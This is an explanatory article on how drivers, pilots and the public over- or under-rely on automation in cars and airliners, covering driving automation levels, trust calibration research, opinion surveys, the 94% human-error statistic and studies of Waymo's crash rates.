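# Overconfidence in Automated Cars and Aircraft, and Overreliance on Them

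## What do cars and aircraft automate, and when is reliance too much?

Vehicle automation uses sensors, computers and motors to do some or all of a driver's or pilot's work. Airline pilots have flown with autopilots since the 1930s. In cars, automation ranges from cruise control, which holds a set speed, to taxis with nobody behind the wheel. Nearly all of these systems still need a person to set them up, watch them or take over when they reach their limits. That person has to decide how much to leave to the machine, and people make the mistake of relying on it too much or too little.

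Overconfidence is the belief that a system is more reliable, or more widely capable, than it is. Overreliance is the act of leaving more to a machine than its reliability justifies, by failing to monitor it, following it when it is wrong, or using it outside its operating domain (the roads, places, speeds and weather its makers designed it for). Underreliance, the opposite error, is ignoring, overriding or switching off a machine that would have done better.

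### The driving levels

Carmakers and regulators sort driving systems into six levels, which come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering society. In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, the work divides like this:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
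|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and brief emergency help | Drives and watches the road |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to act at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a limited service area | Rides as a passenger |
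| 5 | Does all the driving, on every road and in all conditions | Rides as a passenger |

Level 2, or partial automation, now covers some very capable cars. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* describes a November 2026 demonstration in San Francisco of a Mercedes-Benz system that drives to an address the owner enters. The person in the driver's seat must still keep watch. According to SAE's chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), you are driving at this level "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

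At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road, but few cars have ever offered it. BMW sold such a system for its 7 Series from March 2024, for an extra €6,000. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, drivers could do other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. BMW and Mercedes both decided in 2026 to drop their systems, which S&P Global (2026) said had limited use and kept deactivating. On 2 December 2026 the Chinese carmaker BYD announced a licence to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h on public motorways. Matta reported in *BYD gegen Mercedes* that the licence covers only BYD's own test cars and that customers may have to wait until about 2028.

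Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles are the standard example of Level 4, or driverless operation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 5 cars do not exist.

A lower-level car can do far more of the driving than a higher-level one, so the levels shouldn't be read as marks for quality. The Level 2 Mercedes copes with city streets from door to door, while the Level 3 BMW managed a slow motorway queue. The BMW's driver was allowed to stop watching, though, because the system had to detect when it was reaching its limits and call the driver back in time.

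At Level 2, the car might not prompt the driver to take control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, reproduced this problem in a driving simulator with 24 drivers. While overtaking, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist as though it had not detected them, and no alarm sounded. The driver had to notice and turn the wheel to prevent a collision. Engineers call the return of control to the human a takeover, whether or not the system prompts it.

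### What an airliner automates

Pilots share the work with several machines at once. The flight management computer stores the route, a navigation database, and figures for the aircraft's weight and performance. It uses these to calculate the aircraft's position, the path to the next point on the route, and a suitable altitude and speed.

The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In its simpler modes, it holds a heading, altitude or rate of climb that a pilot has dialled into a panel. In others, it follows the path from the flight management computer, and it can land the aircraft at suitably equipped airports. The autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) adjusts the engines to hold a target speed or a set thrust. Together, these systems can fly an airliner from shortly after take-off to the runway at its destination without a pilot touching the control column.

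Envelope protection works even when a pilot flies by hand. Computers keep the aircraft within limits of speed, bank and pitch, and keep the wing's angle to the oncoming air below the point where it stalls, or loses lift. On Airbus's electronically controlled airliners, a pilot normally cannot exceed the main limits, however hard he or she pulls. On Boeing's, the controls get heavier near the limits, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed them. Some aircraft with conventional controls have a simpler device, the stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward when a stall is near. Certain sensor and computer failures disable some of these protections, so a crew can lose them just when flying becomes difficult.

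The crew still enter and check the route, usually fly the take-off and most landings by hand, lower the flaps and wheels, talk to controllers, and decide what to do about weather and fuel. They also choose the autopilot's modes, and a mistake there can be hard to spot. On some Airbus types, similar digits on the panel set an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another, and the autopilot flies whichever the crew selected. Casner and Hutchins (2019) describe how automation fundamentally changed the job of flying and sometimes created new distractions for pilots.

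An airliner on autopilot is most like a Level 2 car in how it divides duties, since the crew must monitor the autopilot and remain responsible for the flight. But an airliner normally has two professionally trained pilots, and at cruising height they usually have more time to deal with a fault than a driver has to avoid hitting the car in front.

### Reliability, belief and behaviour

A system's reliability is how often it does its task correctly, per mile, flight hour, flight or decision, in a given set of conditions. This is different from what a person believes about that reliability, and from what the person then does. People often confuse these three things, for instance when they treat a survey about trust as a measure of how closely drivers watch the road.

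As an invented example, suppose a car system makes one dangerous error every 5,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 95% of these errors. If the system errs once in *m* miles and the driver catches a share *c* of its errors, an uncaught error occurs once in *m*/(1 − *c*) miles, which here is 100,000. If the driver stops watching, an uncaught error occurs once in 5,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet only two or three errors in that time and could easily go months without one, so the system would seem nearly perfect to the driver even though leaving it unwatched would make uncaught errors twenty times as frequent.

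So no single level of reliability makes reliance safe. Safety also depends on how bad an error would be and whether a person watching could do anything about it.

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the research, gives the standard account of how belief leads to behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose by it. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which shapes what a person intends to do, but people can act on their intentions only if circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers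 detected 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect if attitude determined behaviour.

In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) distinguishes between reported trust, the intention to delegate, actual use and understanding of the system's limits, and treats readiness to take control as separate from all four. A driver can willingly hand over the driving and still not be ready to take control again.

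### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

The usual terms for bad reliance date from 1997, when the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching a system on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to fail to monitor the system or to make biased decisions. Psychologists call the failure to monitor complacency. They use the term automation bias when people follow a machine's advice, or treat the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well, in place of other evidence. Most misuse is inadvertent and happens when a person relies on an assumption about the machine that no longer holds.

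Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Often the designers did not allow for how rare the danger is. Suppose a real hazard arises on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of real hazards but also sounds on 1% of safe flights. Crews will hear about 100 false alarms for every true one. A pilot who learns to doubt that alarm is reasoning quite well from experience, but will probably also doubt it when the hazard is real.

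Abuse is a fault of designers and managers, who automate whatever they can with too little regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator to do the rest. Partial automation in cars can be criticized for this. George and colleagues call it a paradox that drivers must stay constantly attentive while having much less to do. The distinction between misuse and abuse matters for blame, because a driver who stops watching may be misusing a system whose makers gave the driver a job that people do badly.

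Lee and See tied misuse and disuse to calibration, meaning how closely trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust leads towards misuse and distrust towards disuse. Trust that is correct on average is not enough. It also needs resolution, their term for a large change in capability producing a correspondingly large change in trust, and specificity, which means that trust follows the system's reliability in the situation at hand. A driver with well-calibrated trust might rely on lane steering on a dry motorway, doubt it at a junction, and start to doubt it on the motorway once heavy rain begins.

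A table of trust against reliability has four cells. Two real cases belong in the overtrust cell. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried Autopilot and wrote that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Despite its name, Autopilot is a Level 2 car system. The remaining examples in the table are illustrations.

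| | Reliable enough for the task | Not reliable enough for the task |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Car: a passenger reads in a Waymo taxi inside its service area. Aircraft: a crew let the autopilot hold altitude in cruise while they study the weather ahead. | Car: McNeill deals with email while Autopilot drives. Aircraft: the A320 pilots leave the autopilot in control until the crash. |
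| The person distrusts it | Car: a drowsy guest turns down the same taxi and drives home. Aircraft: a pilot disbelieves a stick pusher that is rightly lowering the nose, and pulls against it. | Car: a driver switches off lane steering where roadworks have removed the markings. Aircraft: a crew whose airspeed readings disagree disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. |

Whether a system is reliable enough depends on the task, so the answer can change within minutes. Lane steering that a driver rightly switches off in roadworks may be reliable enough two miles further on.

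The grid leaves out behaviour, and people don't always act on what they believe. A nurse driving home after a night shift might know that her car's lane steering fails on faded markings, but be so exhausted that her eyes close. This is overreliance without overconfidence, and another warning about the system's limits would not help her, because she already knows them. McNeill's case is partly similar. He admitted in the same email that what he did was "not a recommended use", though he had also grown very comfortable with the system.

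People can also be overconfident in automation without relying on it too much. An owner may be convinced that a Level 2 car could take him home unaided, yet keep his eyes on the road because an alarm sounds whenever he looks away. A pilot may believe the autopilot is infallible, yet check its every mode change because the airline's procedures require it. Either might become overreliant if the alarm or the procedures were removed.

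### Better than the human, compared with what?

The claim that a machine is better than a human driver or pilot can refer to three comparisons: the machine alone with the human alone, the human and machine together with the human alone, or the two together with the machine alone. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The invented car system shows why. Suppose a driver without it makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles, and the machine alone makes one every 5,000. If the driver catches 95% of the machine's errors, the two together make one every 100,000 miles, half as often as the driver alone. At 90%, the advantage disappears. If the driver's attention slips and he or she catches only half, they make one every 10,000 miles, and the driver would have been safer without the system, even though the machine hasn't changed.

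Adding a human supervisor to a good machine can also make it perform worse. Suppose a driverless car errs once in 500,000 miles, and its nervous supervisor wrongly grabs the wheel once in 200,000. Even if the supervisor caught all the car's errors, there would be fewer errors with the car driving alone.

Waymo's taxis provide evidence on how the machine alone compares with a human alone, and IIHS therefore separated crashes in driverless operation from those in which a person was supervising. George and colleagues note that most driving automation on sale is Level 2, so for most car buyers the relevant comparison is between a driver with the system and a driver without it. Waymo's record doesn't justify a Tesla owner relaxing at the wheel, because it doesn't measure how a driver and a system perform together. In aviation, the hardest claim to test is that the machine would do better without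 the crew, since no airliner carries passengers without pilots on board.

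## Do people believe that machines drive and fly better than humans?

Most people do not believe that a machine would drive them more safely than a person would, and most would rather not ride in a self-driving car. Confidence is much higher among people who already use automation, including owners of Level 2 cars, which need constant supervision.

### What the public believes

In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala come close to asking this question directly. Of 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026, about one in five trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable, and 24.7% said they would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car.

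The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults that same February, and its results nearly agree with Batur and Pendyala's when comfort is counted the same way. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 7% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, 16% would be "somewhat comfortable", and 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable. Batur and Pendyala counted "somewhat comfortable" as comfort, which would make Pew's figure 23%.

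Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 13% of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and six in ten were afraid to. The rise may be noise, because AAA surveyed 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. The share of drivers who are afraid has changed by more than this in the past. Shortly after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, it was 73%, up from 63%, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). It fell to 55% by 2022 and rose to 68% a year later.

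Between February and May 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo's taxis are common. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). But LAist reports that only 12% said the same of ride-hailing apps such as Uber, so residents seem to trust human drivers only slightly more. The researchers couldn't tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the other drivers around it. For safety from harassment and crime, driverless cars rated higher than ride-hailing, by 23% to 17%.

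British respondents are warier still. When YouGov polled 1,000 adults in October 2025, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal, and 6% said they would choose a driverless one. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most uneasy of the eight publics, at 73%. Most polls measure comfort, which can differ from belief about safety. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that Londoners are mostly uncomfortable with such cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

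Opinion also varies between cities that have self-driving taxis. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit republished, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively. A campaign group's poll in Texas, reported in FOX 4's *Poll* (2026), found that 36% of respondents in Austin considered the vehicles safe, against 22% in Houston. These results can't be used to rank the three cities, because the San Francisco figures don't measure whether people think the cars are safe, and the group behind the Texas poll wants tighter rules.

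In the best-known survey on automated flying, *Flying solo* (2017), the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people, of whom 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17% said they probably would. *Indian and American consumer perceptions of cockpit configuration policy* (Winter et al., 2015) covered intermediate arrangements, such as one pilot on board and another on the ground, and found that respondents in both countries preferred two pilots in the cockpit. Neither study shows that people think a computer flies worse than a human. A passenger might expect the computer to hold a course more precisely and still want a pilot on board who shares the risk.

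### Owners who treat a supervised car as self-driving

IIHS researchers surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems. IIHS announced the findings in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), and Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli published them in full in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024).

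| System | Users surveyed | Comfortable treating it as self-driving | Hands on the wheel | If the driver steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise | 200 | 53% | Not needed for long periods | Lane centring pauses until the driver stops |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | 42% | Needed almost all the time | Lane centring switches off |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% | Needed almost all the time | Lane centring stays on |

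All three groups said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than without it. Super Cruise users were the most likely to think that an activity they considered unsafe in ordinary driving became safe once the system was on.

The design of the systems may explain some of the gap. ProPILOT drivers can steer along with the car, which regularly reminds them that they are driving. But owners chose their own cars, so differences between the groups may also explain some of it. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, both groups were mostly male, and people who want a car to drive itself will tend to buy the one advertised as doing the most. The IIHS survey also covered only regular users, leaving out owners who tried a system, disliked it and left it off, so the figures probably overstate the confidence of owners in general.

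But regular use had not corrected the misunderstanding. InsideEVs' *IIHS*, an article about an earlier study by the institute, suggested that drivers learn what these systems can and cannot do once they start using them. Many owners in the later survey had had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, yet large numbers were still comfortable treating it as self-driving.

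### How wariness and overconfidence coexist

The public and the owners are partly judging different kinds of automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on annual surveys of about 2,000 drivers, who first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. The foundation asked how much they would trust each level "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening", which is closer to a question about reliability than most polls ask. Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 47.2% were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, compared with 80.6% at Level 5. The analysis left out people who said they understood little about automation, so it may not describe the least informed drivers.

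This makes sense if people see themselves as the safeguard. Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and those who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this just as much as those who had not. The wheel and pedals in a Level 2 car are reassuring, but they protect a driver only while he or she is watching the road, and a driver who feels safe has less reason to watch.

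People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40% of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riders were only 5% of adults, so national averages barely reflect their views, but by those figures they made up roughly 30% of everyone who was that comfortable. Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap in comfort with riding alone, 72% among riders and 21% among non-riders. These gaps don't prove that riding makes people more comfortable, since people who already trust the cars are the most likely to book a ride.

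Some polls find both attitudes. In AAA's 2023 survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, 68% of drivers were afraid of fully self-driving vehicles, while 22% expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. These groups may not overlap, since the two shares add up to only 90%. But a person could consistently hold both views by fearing driverless cars and overestimating the cars now on sale. It is also hard for drivers to tell the levels of automation apart. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) quotes 2018 NHTSA guidance that a very capable Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to the average driver.

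### Safer than the average driver, but not safer than me

Companies that build driverless cars usually promise that the cars will be safer than the average human driver. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (2019), Michael Nees examined whether that would satisfy drivers. Most of the US drivers in his online sample rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they considered themselves before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads.

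Suppose, for example, that an automated car crashes 20% less often than the average driver. A woman who believes she crashes half as often as average would expect switching to the car to increase her risk by 60%, since 0.8 ÷ 0.5 is 1.6. She should refuse if she is right about herself, but if she is actually an average driver, she is turning down a safer car, which is underreliance.

Most drivers can be safer than the mean, because a small number of drunk, reckless or very inexperienced drivers push up the average crash rate. But at most half can be safer than the median driver. Ola Svenson's *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?* (1981) compared people with the median, and 88% of the American students and 77% of the Swedish ones placed themselves on the safer side. At least some of them must have been wrong.

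*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reported three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants and found two biases behind the demand for extreme safety. One was the same better-than-average effect, and the other was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs as well as a person or better. Both biases were hard to change, and the researchers concluded that advocates might do better to talk less about safety. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that people surveyed in China would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

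The better-than-average effect fits owners who would otherwise be driving. In Huseyin (2025), *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*, 73% of more than 1,000 UK drivers said they would trust their own judgement over the car's systems. The effect fits taxi passengers less well, because a Waymo replaces a taxi driver's skill rather than theirs. Algorithm aversion is a more likely explanation for why 85% of Britons still choose the human taxi driver, though a liking for conversation or help with luggage could explain some of that preference.

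### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

People who expect machines to drive better than humans often start from how badly humans drive. Carmakers, technology companies and the US government have all repeated the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes, which suggests that removing the driver would prevent nearly all of them.

The 94% figure comes from a short NHTSA summary by Santokh Singh, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). Investigators studied 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, a sample that represented about 2.2 million. For each crash they coded a single "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, which is often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in about 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%,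 and could not settle on one in the remaining 2%. Singh warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

For example, a driver might turn left across the path of an oncoming car at a junction hidden by a hedge, when the other car is speeding and the lights have no separate phase for turning traffic. An investigator might well code the crash as the turning driver's failure to look properly. Trimming the hedge, slowing the other car or changing the lights could each have prevented it too, but the coding allows only one reason.

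The figure also doesn't measure how often people crash. If drivers made half as many errors and nothing else changed, then of every 100 crashes that happen now, 47 of the 94 assigned to drivers would remain, along with the 6 others. Drivers would still account for 47 of the 53, or 89%. Very good drivers could therefore have nearly as high a share as poor ones.

Replacing the driver also introduces the machine's own errors. Among the crashes assigned to drivers, Singh attributed 41% to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to decisions such as driving too fast, 11% to poor control of the car and 7% to failures such as falling asleep. Computers don't fall asleep, but they can fail to recognise a motorcyclist or choose a bad moment to turn. If automation prevents a share *r* of the driver-assigned crashes and adds new ones equal to a share *n* of the old total, the net reduction is 0.94*r*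 − *n*. If *r* is 60% and *n* is 10%, numbers chosen only for illustration, crashes fall by about 46%, which is a large gain but about half the reduction the slogan implies.

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) attempted a more realistic estimate from the same set of crashes. They found that about a third came purely from failures of perception or from incapacitated drivers, and a car with perfect senses would avoid these. Many of the others involved speeding or illegal manoeuvres, and to avoid them, carmakers would have to put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive quickly. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group with industry members, objected that developers already program their cars to obey traffic law, and that by the study's own numbers such cars would prevent about 72%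 of the crashes. The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how the cars will be programmed, but both are below 94%.

In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, urged the transport department to stop using the statistic. Crash rates per mile are much better evidence if the comparison is fair, but it can easily be unfair, as it is in Tesla's published safety figures, another common source of the belief.

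### Names and advertising

A product's name can create the belief before anyone has driven the car. For *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers, telling them the names of Level 2 systems but not what the systems did. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. But Autopilot was already famous, so some respondents were probably reacting to what they had heard about Teslas rather than to the name.

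Singer and Jenness avoided this problem by using invented names in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study for the AAA Foundation. They briefed 90 people on the same Level 2 system. Half heard it called "AutonoDrive" in a briefing that emphasised what it could do, and half heard it called "DriveAssist" in a briefing that emphasised its limits and the driver's duties. In the first group, 42% said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 11% in the second. The first group also overestimated the system's abilities more. Because the name and the briefing changed together, their effects can't be separated. The experiment may still reflect what happens in showrooms, where impressive names and enthusiastic sales pitches tend to come together.

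Advertising may reinforce this belief. IIHS thought that television commercials for Super Cruise, in which drivers patted their laps and clapped along to a song, had probably contributed to owners' misconceptions, though its survey did not test this. Mukherjee and colleagues use the researcher Liza Dixon's term "autonowashing" for presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is. Pilots might understand a driver's duties roughly correctly from the name Autopilot, because airline crews must monitor an aircraft's autopilot, but most car buyers are not pilots. California now limits by law what carmakers may call such systems.

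### Does belief predict reliance?

A robotaxi passenger relies completely on the machine once the door closes, so beliefs about how well it drives can affect only the decision to get in. They predict even that decision imperfectly. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them considered using it.

Questionnaires are less informative about whether drivers of Level 2 cars watch the road, which they decide again every few seconds. The IIHS owners reported their own habits, and nobody observed them driving. In the 103 interviews with Tesla users that Mukherjee and colleagues cite, some drivers knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe conditions because they did not understand its limits. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) write in *How Much Trust is Enough?* that how far a disposition to trust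 turns into behaviour "remains uncertain". Their data concern facial recognition and biometric payments, but the complacency questionnaire that Lee and See described is also a reason to be cautious about inferring behaviour from answers, because people who scored high on it caught more failures.

Experiments that change people's trust and then measure their behavior are more informative. In *Introduction matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 people in a driving simulator an introduction to the same Level 3 system, written either to raise their trust or to lower it. The high-trust group looked at the road less and at a side task more. When an obstacle required them to take over, they did so more than a second later on average than the low-trust group, and six of them hit it, while nobody in the low-trust group did. So a few paragraphs of text changed both belief and reliance.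 However, the drive lasted only 17 minutes, and someone who has owned a car for a year can also judge it from experience.

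## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often per mile than human drivers. The evidence is good for crashes overall and for those causing injuries, but still limited for deaths. It covers only Waymo, because no other company publishes the mileage needed for the same comparison.

### How IIHS counted the crashes

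The most thorough independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at IIHS, which insurers fund. It compared Waymo's crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 with those of human drivers in the same urban areas.

Crash totals for automated cars and human drivers aren't directly comparable, because companies and private drivers report crashes under different rules. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, and until mid-2025 this included any physical contact, however slight. One company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report only crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and more than half of their crashes are never reported to the police.

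The researchers began with 1,692 federal records. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates and two firms sometimes had to report the same crash, as the robotaxi company Cruise and its owner General Motors did. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then read each incident's written account and dropped 239 that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a human was driving. They dropped two more because the accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

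For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. The answer was always yes if an airbag had deployed, and usually no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and cautiously counted every maybe as a yes. Of the 159 crashes counted as yes, 89 involved Waymos, and 64 of those Waymos had no human driver on board.

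Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
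|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, so it means very little. The gap may be smaller in San Francisco because some human drivers' crashes are missing from the data. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) notes that California requires police forces to submit injury crashes to its state database but not other crashes, and some forces submit few or none of those. In the IIHS figures, more than half of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many of San Francisco's minor crashes are missing. For injury crashes alone,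 Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower than human drivers'.

The overall result depends heavily on how the researchers judged minor incidents. Their 736 crashes included 372 involving driverless Waymos. Counting all of these would give Waymo 7.4 crashes per million miles, far more than the human figure. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they thought too minor to report. This is unlikely, because across all companies the records mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the dismissed crashes. If that share also holds for Waymo, adding those crashes back would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

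Waymo's rate of injury crashes, which depend less on this judgement, was 81% lower than that of human drivers. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but there were so few of these crashes that the difference could be chance. The weakest result was for cyclists, where Waymo's rate was 19% higher than the human one, but it came from three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

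### Waymo's own figures and the insurance claims

Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times as many miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also estimates 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

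The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that Waymo's benchmark predicts. The larger dataset also fills some gaps in the IIHS study. Waymo counts 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where 65 were expected, so the poor cyclist result in the earlier data was probably chance. In Austin, after 21 million miles, Waymo's injury rate is 84% below that of human drivers. The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48%, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

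Waymo has a stake in these results, but it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data, including the federal report number of each crash.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police records in their study, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024). According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people driving recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

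Other people made these claims against a human driver's insurer or against Waymo, so most concern crashes for which someone blamed that driver or Waymo. They are therefore a better guide to fault than crash counts, which include crashes where another driver hit a stationary Waymo. Still, there were only nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims against Waymo. Its cars also record video, which may discourage weak claims.

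### How much the human benchmark matters

Studies can differ widely on the human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. For injury crashes in San Francisco, IIHS puts the rate at 1.27 per million miles and Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high.

One reason is that IIHS and Waymo covered different areas. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's benchmark began with the county-level rates in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), and San Francisco County is little more than the dense city itself.

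Waymo then gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Chen and colleagues, all Waymo employees, divided each county into cells of just over a square kilometre. If humans crash at a rate λ in a cell and Waymo drives *m* miles there, the benchmark is the sum of *m*λ over all the cells, divided by Waymo's total miles. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million elsewhere. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average three crashes per million miles. But if Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its cars should be compared with a human rate of five per million.

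In San Francisco this weighting raised the human crash rate by between 10% and 47%, depending on the severity of the crash. The correction is reasonable because taxis go where passengers are, and busy streets are more dangerous. Differences between cities can be even larger. Autonomous Vehicle International reports Waymo research in which drivers on surface streets in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, so a national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

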